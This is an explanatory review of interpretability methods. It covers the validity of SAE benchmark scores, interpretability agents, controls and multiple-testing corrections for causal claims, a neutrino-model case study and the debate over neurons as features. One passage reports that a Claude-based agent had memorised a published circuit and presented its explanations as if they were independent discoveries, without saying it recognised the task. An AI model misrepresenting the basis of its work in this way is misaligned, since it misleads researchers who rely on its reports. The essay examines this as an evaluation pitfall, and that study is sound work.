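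Both tests use ablation, but neither is a causal test of the language model. They use only recorded activations and the SAE, without running the model's later layers. The ablation changes a probe's input, so a latent can score well even if the model never uses it.

There is also evidence that these scores are poor measures of SAE quality. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the planted features of SynthSAEBench and compared each SAE's score with how closely its decoder directions matched the planted ones. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means both measures rank the SAEs in the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

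| Test | Few latents | Many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1 or 16 latents) | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| SCR (10 or 500) | 0.65 | −0.64 |
| TPP (10 or 500) | −0.03 | 0.60 |
| TPP for features beyond the SAE's capacity (10 or 500) | 0.42 | 0.71 |

With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get worse SCR scores. Even with 10 latents, an artificial SAE that contained exactly the right directions and activations scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The trained SAEs had room for only about a quarter of the planted features, and the last row is a control that uses the rest. A good test should not reward SAEs for features they had no room to learn, but TPP tracked quality better on those features than on the ones the SAEs could learn.

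On Gemma-2-2B, where the true features are unknown, Chanin followed four SAEs through training. With 500 latents, SCR and TPP both fell as training went on, as though the SAEs were getting worse. He recommends using neither test. This also affects some of SAEBench's conclusions. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs were best on five of eight tests despite somewhat worse reconstruction, and SCR and TPP are two of those five.

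Sparse probing was the most reliable test, particularly a version with 113 datasets instead of five. But even this version could barely distinguish the four similar Matryoshka SAEs that Chanin compared. On several other tests, a different SAE scored highest for each of the three random seeds used in training.

### Probing on unfamiliar data

Two studies in 2025 found that probes on SAE latents did worse on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes on the activations. If latents correspond to clear concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them might be expected to do better than one that can use every detail of the activation. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared probes on SAE latents with logistic regression on the activations. According to Chanin's summary, the SAE probes did worse when training data was scarce, when labels contained errors, and when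 the test data differed from the training data. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes were better than probes on latents at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Together with other failures, this led the team to give SAEs a lower priority, in keeping with its pragmatic position.

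One objection is that these experiments did not test what makes latents useful. An algorithm chose the latents by how well they predicted the training labels, so it could choose one that worked only by coincidence. This could happen even with an SAE that split every activation into perfectly understandable parts. In SHIFT, by contrast, a person reads the latents and removes those that should be irrelevant. A fairer test would let people remove irrelevant latents when the task is to detect harmful intent, then compare the result on unfamiliar prompts.

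The reply is that a good dictionary should contain one or a few latents for a concept that a linear probe can find easily. If latents had done about as well as the probe, one could still prefer them because they are easier to read. A clear gap suggests that the SAE has missed the concept or that "harmful intent" isn't a single feature of the model. The reply seems right as a criticism of SAEs meant to give a complete list of concepts, but the objection still holds against the broader conclusion that human-selected latents can't help. Either way, probing accuracy does not show which directions the model uses.

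### Agents that explain circuits

In newer systems, a language model does more of the research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 that proposes hypotheses about an attention head or MLP layer, runs interventions and revises its explanation. They gave it the parts of six circuits that human researchers had described, including the one for the name task in GPT-2 small. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions.

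The agent seemed competitive with human experts, but overall it did no better than the same model given a fixed set of experimental results in a single request. The matching was also fairly easy. Each circuit had only two to seven published descriptions, so a random choice would be right 14 to 50 percent of the time.

The published descriptions were not always good reference answers. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent didn't consistently find this pattern, which would normally count as a mistake. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases.

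Memorisation was another problem. Claude could list the heads in the name-task circuit and the function of each when asked directly, without any experiments. During the evaluation it never mentioned recognising the task, and it usually avoided the published terms, so its explanations looked like independent discoveries. It showed no sign of knowing the paper on another circuit, but it could guess a similar algorithm from the task alone.

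Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on memory by mixing shuffled results with its experimental results. Accuracy changed little until the shuffled results made up more than 70 percent of the mixture, then fell sharply, so the agent was using the experiments to some extent. Accuracy may have stayed stable at lower levels because the agent remembered the answers or because it could still detect the pattern despite the shuffled results.

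They also propose a score that needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so the size of the change serves as a distance between them. A grouping scores well if heads are closer to others in their own group than to those in the next nearest group. The scale runs from −1 to 1. Random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18 on average, and human experts' groupings between 0.02 and 0.21. It is harder for an agent to score well from memory because the score depends on the model's behaviour. However, the score evaluates only the groups, so an agent could group the right heads together and still describe their function wrongly.

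### When explanation scores disagree

Different graders can also score the same description differently because they test different things. A description such as "mathematical writing" may get a high detection score because it identifies the right texts, but a low fuzzing score because it doesn't identify the right symbols within them.

Kim and colleagues collected descriptions of 16,384 latents in Gemma-2-9B from three language models and graded each description in three ways. Three experts inspected some of the latents, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. The categories included "well explained" and "noisy", the latter for latents whose activating texts have no coherent pattern. On a reference set of 233 latents, labels based on scores alone put 58 percent of the noisy latents in the "well explained" category and correctly identified only 10 percent. Labels from the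 individual experts' sessions correctly identified 67 to 87 percent.

The automatic method was easy to beat, because a latent could count as well explained with an average score of 0.35, which is below the 0.5 or so that guessing gives. One of the researchers produced the reference labels with a language model, so they weren't an independent source of truth. The experts agreed only moderately to substantially, mainly because some were stricter than others about what counted as a coherent pattern. Human judgement seems to catch errors that the scores miss, but it doesn't provide a ground truth either.

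### Why scores and true features drift apart

Some errors persist because the description and its grade are both based on the same latent's activations on similar texts, and often come from the same language model. If that model misses a spelling pattern when it writes the description, it may miss it again when it grades the description. Using several models helps less if they have learned to make similar mistakes. In the agent experiments, even the judge showed signs of having memorized the published name-task circuit.

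A method can also score well by using shortcuts that are easier to learn than true features. The best protection is to score a substitute that has only the shortcut. For Bias in Bios, the substitute was an SAE on the embedding layer. For an agent, it could be the same language model without access to the experiments. If the substitute does about as well, the score does not support the claim that the original relies on more than the shortcut.

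Finally, researchers train many SAEs, publish the one that scores best and use it as the starting point for the next. When Chanin repeated TPP on one SAE with different random seeds and 50 ablated latents, the average score was 0.094 and the standard deviation 0.021. If a researcher compares 20 equally good SAEs whose scores have this much normally distributed noise, the highest score will average about 0.133, which looks like a 42 percent improvement. Scoring the best SAE again with a new seed would remove this advantage, but not one that comes from a shortcut, because the shortcut would raise the new score just as much.

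## Controls for a causal claim, applied to neurons

A control repeats an experiment on something that should not produce the effect, to measure how much of the result would have occurred anyway. When Hoang and colleagues ablated latents for operations such as copying, accuracy fell by at least 4 percentage points. Ablating random latents lowered accuracy by 2 points, so half of the smallest drop could have come from the damage that any ablation does.

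### Random directions of equal size

The simplest control for steering is to push the activation the same distance in random directions, at the same layer and token. For a neuron, that distance is its value times the length of its output vector, so a neuron with a value of 2 and an output vector of length 3 changes the activation as much as one with a value of 6 and an output vector of length 1.

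If the candidate is no different from the random directions, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among them by effect. With 20 random directions, it would have a 1 in 21 chance (about 4.8 percent) of ranking first.

Comparing a candidate feature with random directions is an easy control to pass. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any particular feature is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so a random push of length 10 moves the activation only about 0.16 along that feature. If pushing along the candidate has a larger effect than random pushes, that shows the model is sensitive to the candidate, but a mixture of features like "French praise" would pass the same test. Random combinations of real latents are a harder comparison because the model is more likely to respond to them.

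### An untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in its brain, without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for any case where a complete analysis finds an explanation in a system with no relevant mechanism.

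The paper's own example uses BERT with random weights. The test takes 300 sentences from film reviews, averages the activations over each sentence, and correlates the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the review is positive. Some of the correlations pass the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. A simple probe also predicts the label better than chance.

Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to deal with because it may be real. Some words are more common in positive reviews, and even a random network distinguishes words. The probe should therefore be compared with the random network rather than with chance. Heap and colleagues showed why this comparison matters when they found that explanation scores were often similar for trained and random models.

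Random weights throughout are only one option. The paper lists three others, and each can answer a different question about a result.

| Replacement for the trained network | Question |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Does the result require any training? |
| Random weights in one block | Does it depend on what that block learned? |
| A random rotation of the activations | Does it depend on these particular axes? |
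| A partly trained network | Does it appear before the network can do the task? |

Makelov and colleagues used the second option when they gave one MLP random weights. They repeated both the search for a direction and the final measurement. Repeating the search matters because a flexible search can, on its own, find a direction that falsely passes the test.

A result that beats all four replacements may still have several explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons. The main problem for probes and SAEs is underspecification, where many explanations fit the same observations. The main problem for causal tests is overdetermination, where several mechanisms are each enough to produce the behaviour, as in the network that computes max(a, b). Either neuron in that network would look better than its counterpart in an untrained network, but neither is the only praise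 neuron. The paper proposes more targeted interventions to address overdetermination.

### Matched features and held-out inputs

Controls that use random directions or untrained networks don't show that an effect is specific to one concept. Suppose ablating a "French" latent makes a model worse at naming the language of a text. Ablating a latent for formal writing might do the same if it fires as often and as strongly. The experimenter should therefore run the same test on latents that represent other concepts but fire about as often and, when ablated, change the norm of the activation vector by about as much.

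It is best to measure how ablating each latent affects both outputs. If the labels are right, ablating "French" should mainly affect answers about language, and ablating "formal" should mainly affect answers about style. If both ablations mainly affect answers about language, those answers may simply be easy to disturb.

The inputs need controls too. An experimenter who picks the best of many latents, layers and strengths on some prompts is partly selecting for luck, so the effect should be measured again on prompts that played no part in the choice. Holding out a random tenth of the prompts is often not enough, because a method can work on new sentences but fail on new names, as the nonlinear maps for the name task did.

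### Correcting for many tests

Suppose an experimenter tests all 16,384 latents of an SAE and accepts every effect with a p-value below 0.05, meaning that an effect this large would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time. If none of the latents has a real effect, about 16,384 × 0.05 = 819 will still pass. If 1,000 pass, most of them could be false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each latent here would need a p-value below about 0.000003. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5 percent, but it can miss many real features. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the accepted candidates. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

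p₍k₎ ≤ kq/m,

where m is the number of tests and q is the share of false alarms that the experimenter will tolerate. It then accepts the first k candidates. With q = 0.1 and 16,384 latents, accepting 200 requires the 200th p-value to be at most 0.0012. About 20 latents would pass that threshold by chance, which is a tenth of 200.

Ranking a latent against 20 random directions can't produce a p-value that small, because the lowest possible value is 1/21. Each latent would need more than 800 controls. It usually takes less compute to choose a few candidate latents using one set of inputs, then run the controls only for those candidates using another set.

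Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tried a different way of limiting false discoveries. For each latent, the method creates an artificial partner, a "knockoff", that has the same correlations with the other latents but adds no information about the label. It then fits one classifier to all the latents and knockoffs together and compares their weights:

W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|.

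For a latent with no real connection to the label, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are false alarms. The method uses the lowest threshold t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

For example, if 50 latents reach 0.2 and 4 reach −0.2, the estimate is 5/50 = 0.1, so all 50 pass at q = 0.1.

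Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active latents of an SAE on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews and a false discovery rate of 0.1. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents reached it. By the formula, at most 11 can have scored −0.158 or lower. The method limits false discoveries but doesn't show how many real connections it misses, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75 percent of the latents carry no relevant signal doesn't follow. The method also assumes that the knockoffs match the latents' distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, which poorly matches values that are never negative and often exactly zero.

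Even perfect knockoffs would show only that the 129 latents are associated with sentiment, and association is the lowest rung of the causal ladder. To limit false discoveries about causes, an experimenter needs to compute p-values from interventions, and can then apply the Benjamini-Hochberg method to them in the same way.

### Three checks in a neutrino model

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, combined most of these controls in a short protocol that others could copy. They studied PolarBERT, a transformer that processes light signals from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. PolarBERT compresses each event into a summary of 256 numbers, and a small network (the direction head) uses only this summary to estimate where the neutrino came from. The researchers trained an SAE with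 1,024 latents on the summaries.

A latent had to pass three checks:

1. **Association.** Its activity must distinguish events that have some property from events that don't, first on the data used to find it and then on new data.
2. **Selectivity.** It must still do so when the two groups of events are alike in five other respects, such as total charge (a measure of brightness) and the neutrino's true direction.
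3. **Causal relevance.** Removing it, or giving it the value from a contrasting event, must change the output more than doing the same to latents that fire about equally often.

They split a million simulated events into separate sets for training the SAE, checking its reconstruction, finding candidates, validating them and running the interventions. They also fixed the thresholds in advance and repeated the work on four SAEs with different random seeds.

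The best candidate latent fires on bright events with few unreliable signals. Its activation is higher for such an event than for a dim, unreliable one 91 percent of the time, and 79 percent of the time after matching on the other variables. Those variables therefore explain some of the original association, but not all of it.

The direction head hardly used this latent. Removing it increased the error in the estimated direction by 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for the matched latents. For scale, replacing the whole summary with its average turned the estimate by 56 degrees. Giving the latent a value from another kind of event made no difference either.

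A null result like this could mean that the edit had failed, so the researchers also needed a case where the same edit should have an effect (a positive control). They trained a second head on the same summaries to predict the size of the direction error, which clearly depends on how bright and clean an event is. The table compares the two heads, and its last column gives the change in log(predicted error + 1°).

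| Latents removed | Change in direction error | Change in predicted log error |
|---|---|---|
| The bright-and-clean latent | +0.03° | +0.31 |
| 194 latents that fire more on clean events | −0.02° | +0.78 |
| 135 latents that fire more on unreliable events | −0.01° | −0.085 |

A rise of 0.31 multiplies the predicted error (plus one degree) by about 1.36. With all four SAEs, the bright-and-clean latent had a clear effect on the second head but not on the direction head. The edit therefore removes information that a network can use but the direction head doesn't. Backup copies are unlikely to explain this, because the direction head receives only the summary and removing 194 related latents had no effect.

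Another latent shows why the order of the checks matters. Its average activity rose steadily with brightness, and removing it increased the direction error by 11 to 15 degrees, far more than removing any latent in the table. Someone who started with ablation might have concluded that the model uses brightness to find the direction. But this latent failed the selectivity check, and both raising and lowering its value made the estimates worse. If the head used it as a measure of brightness, we would expect the two changes to have opposite effects on the estimate. Instead, the summary seems to work only when this latent is at its normal value.

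The protocol's third check compared each latent with only 20 matched latents, so beating all of them is not strong evidence by itself. The minimum effect size and the repeats with other SAEs compensate for much of this weakness. One latent for unreliable signals passed as a cause of the predicted error in the main SAE, but its counterparts in two other SAEs had effects too small to count, and the fourth SAE had no counterpart.

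### Are neurons already the features?

In late 2026, several groups argued that researchers had been wrong to give up on neurons. These controls are well suited to the dispute because a neuron is a candidate feature like any other.

In most recent language models, each neuron of an MLP layer computes two numbers from the residual stream, passes one of them (the gate) through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. The product is the neuron's activation, which can be positive or negative. The neuron then multiplies a fixed output vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons describe a model as sparsely as SAE latents do. They also used gradients to trace circuits through the neurons.

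In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own neurons are its legible parts and that the best-known evidence for superposition had been misread. That evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier he had studied with Chris Olah in 2019, in which a car feature in one layer seemed to spread over unrelated dog neurons in the next. They took this to mean that the network stored "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons would recover it. Cammarata now writes that "nothing reads that combination" and that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

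This argument applies the weights standard, under which "car" spread over dog neurons isn't a feature, just as "French praise" isn't one in the toy review network. The argument is a good reason to withdraw the example, but it doesn't show that other networks have no superposition. The small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained certainly have it.

A flip test could check the claim about the weights. The experimenter would take a picture of a dog, add the "car" combination to the dog neurons, and see whether the network's later evidence for cars increases. The control would be to add random combinations of the same neurons, with the same length. If nothing later in the network uses the "car" combination, adding it should increase the evidence for cars no more than adding the random ones does. Steering an ordinary car neuron in the same layer would be a positive control. Without one,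 finding no effect could just mean that the measurement was too crude.

Cammarata's evidence from retraining is stronger than this one example. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent were. This comparison controls for size and data, so a shortage of neurons probably doesn't explain why the original layer was hard to interpret. Neurons were also mostly easy to interpret in versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. The smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for all cars, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated things.

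Each neuron has two "poles", one for each sign of its activation. His main figure for language models is that roughly 90 percent of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

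The 90 percent figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", grew during training to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He treats this as one job that has branched out, and acknowledges that the percentages change with the threshold for weak activations and with how one groups related meanings. Because the rule is so flexible, the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many random combinations of neurons the same judge would also label as having "one main job". A flip test would avoid some of this difficulty, because the experimenter has to predict the neuron's effect on the output before measuring it.

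Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two sides. She expects features to overlap in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, arguing that the residual stream needs compression much more and that overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. A method that breaks a model's weights into components also finds fewer active components in MLPs than there are neurons. If she is right, neurons could be good units for describing what MLPs compute, but researchers would still need other methods to find directions in the residual stream.

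### How many neurons a model needs

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs (experts). When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

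This is an intervention on the real model, so it shows more than a count of small activations would. A useful comparison would be to describe the same activations with random perpendicular directions instead of neurons. The values along those directions would be roughly normally distributed, and the strongest 7.8 percent would account for only about 38 percent of the squared length. The loss would probably rise much more, and the difference would measure how special the neurons are.

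The average can also hide a large effect on a small share of tokens. If all the extra loss fell on 5 percent of the tokens, whose loss had been average before, their loss would rise by 58 percent. The test also doesn't check any claim about what a neuron means. A model could depend on a few neurons at a time even if each of them had ten unrelated functions.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extends the sparsity test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It fixes the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 percent and measures how many neurons each model has to keep. The share of neurons kept fell with size in all four families of dense models (those without experts). In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose.

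| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Testing many models guards against choosing a favourable one, and here it changes the conclusion. The neurons needed are sparse as a share of the total, but there are still a lot of them. The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers and needs about 4,600 neurons per layer for a single token, far more than anyone could read. Part of the increase may come from the method. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so 2.9 percent of it is a smaller amount and therefore a stricter standard. The result is also compatible with Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one job, since a larger model might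 use more neurons that are each easy to understand. The post promises a separate labelling study to test his figure of 90 percent.

The figure for Qwen3.6 also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, and kept every neuron in a shared expert that processes every token. If the shared expert is counted, they kept about 18 percent of the active neurons. When all the active neurons are ranked together, keeping 12 percent gives the same rise in loss.

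The same study includes a matched control for mixture-of-experts models. An expert's neurons look unusually selective, meaning their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but the router has already sorted the tokens that reach them. In two models, the neurons looked almost as selective when the study replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering method. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. This may not be true of Qwen3.6, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

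### Descriptions that stand in for a neuron

Tigges and colleagues also asked whether a short description can replace a neuron. Language-model agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Given only this description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test has the same weakness as the detection scores for SAE latents, because random passages are easy to reject. Passages on closely related subjects would be a fairer control.

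Their simulation test is more demanding. It ablates a neuron, which raises the model's loss, and then fills in the activations that a judge predicts from the description, token by token. For strong activations, the predictions reversed 73 percent of the increase in loss that the best possible simulation could reverse. If ablation raised the loss by 100 units and the best possible simulation could reverse 80 of them, a score of 73 percent would mean that the predictions reversed about 58.

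This test puts the predicted values back into the model, so a description scores well if it gets the important activations right. The result is good evidence that the descriptions capture when these neurons fire strongly, but weaker evidence about what the neurons do, because each simulated neuron keeps its real output vector. A description that was right about the inputs but omitted the effect would work equally well. Using predictions from the description of another neuron in the same layer with a similar firing rate would show how much of the 73 percent depends on having the right description.

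In a third test, the agents used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens did. This tests the descriptions on new inputs, but it can't reveal other uses of a neuron that its description leaves out, because the agents wouldn't write text for those.

To find such uses, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones respond to it, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. This part of the work includes random-direction baselines, which are the right kind of control for the claim because any direction has a few inputs that activate it most, and a capable agent can often find something those inputs share. The neurons are special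 only to the extent that random directions need more modes or have less coherent ones.

All of these results have been shown only for the texts the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes this its main objection, since interpretability is largely meant to predict what models will do in unfamiliar situations. It proposes several kinds of held-out text: patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt, random words, strings known to make models behave oddly, system prompts, and jailbreaks. It also suggests testing whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than a simple baseline, reading the prompt. For example, an accurate description of a Colorado neuron may add nothing when the prompt is about Denver.

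### What neurons write

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password cracker and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The answers are "John the Ripper" and "John". The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it adds "John" in both cases. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

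In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1 percent of the time. When neurons' outputs were moved to other layers, they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Both results support the idea that a neuron's output can be simpler than its inputs. The first depends on a judgement of which concepts are unrelated, so it raises the same question about random directions as Cammarata's 90 percent. The second is a causal test of an unusual claim, that the meaning of an output vector doesn't depend on which layer the neuron is in.

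Shone and Dunlap usually had to switch off many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. This fits the evidence on backups and self-repair, and it means ablating a single neuron will often have little effect even if its label is right.

Shone and Dunlap reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that neurons are also useful in practice. Steering with a neuron's output vector worked about as well as trained steering methods. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These comparisons are sensible for someone who wants a tool that takes few resources, but they don't establish that the model uses the neurons for the same purpose, because steering with a vector can work even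 if the model doesn't normally produce it in that situation.

### A flip test for one neuron

The "John" neuron would be a good subject for a proper flip test. The base could be the question "Who wrote the second Gospel?" (Mark), and the source could be "Who wrote the fourth Gospel?" (John). The experimenter would copy the neuron's value from the source into the base and predict that "John" becomes more likely relative to "Mark", while the answer to "In which language was this Gospel written?" stays the same. Copying a real value also means the experimenter doesn't have to choose its sign, which could easily go wrong because this neuron promotes "John" when its activation is negative.

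As controls, the experimenter would choose neurons in the same layer that promote other names, such as "Peter", and use them to change the residual stream by a vector of the same length. The change from a "Peter" neuron should make "Peter" more likely, but not "John". Adding a few random vectors of that length would show how much the probabilities of the two names change by chance. The experimenter should then test the prediction on questions that were not used to find the neuron, including some unrelated to the Bible or passwords.

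A neuron is much less likely than a direction learned by DAS to pass a causal test by joining an unused signal to a dormant pathway, because nobody has searched through a vast number of combinations to find it. But the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, so testing them all at the 5 percent level would still produce around 67,000 false positives if no label were right.

Copying one neuron will probably not change the model's answer from "Mark" to "John", because many neurons contribute to a fact. The experimenter should therefore also plan a test that copies a whole group of neurons with relevant labels, and compare it with equally large groups whose labels concern other names. If only the group with relevant labels changes the answer, the labels have predicted something about the model's behaviour that a list of the texts that most activate each neuron could not. If any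 group of that size changes it, the labels have added nothing. GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons mostly failed their causal test. Repeating that test with the new descriptions would show whether better labels and newer models have made a difference.
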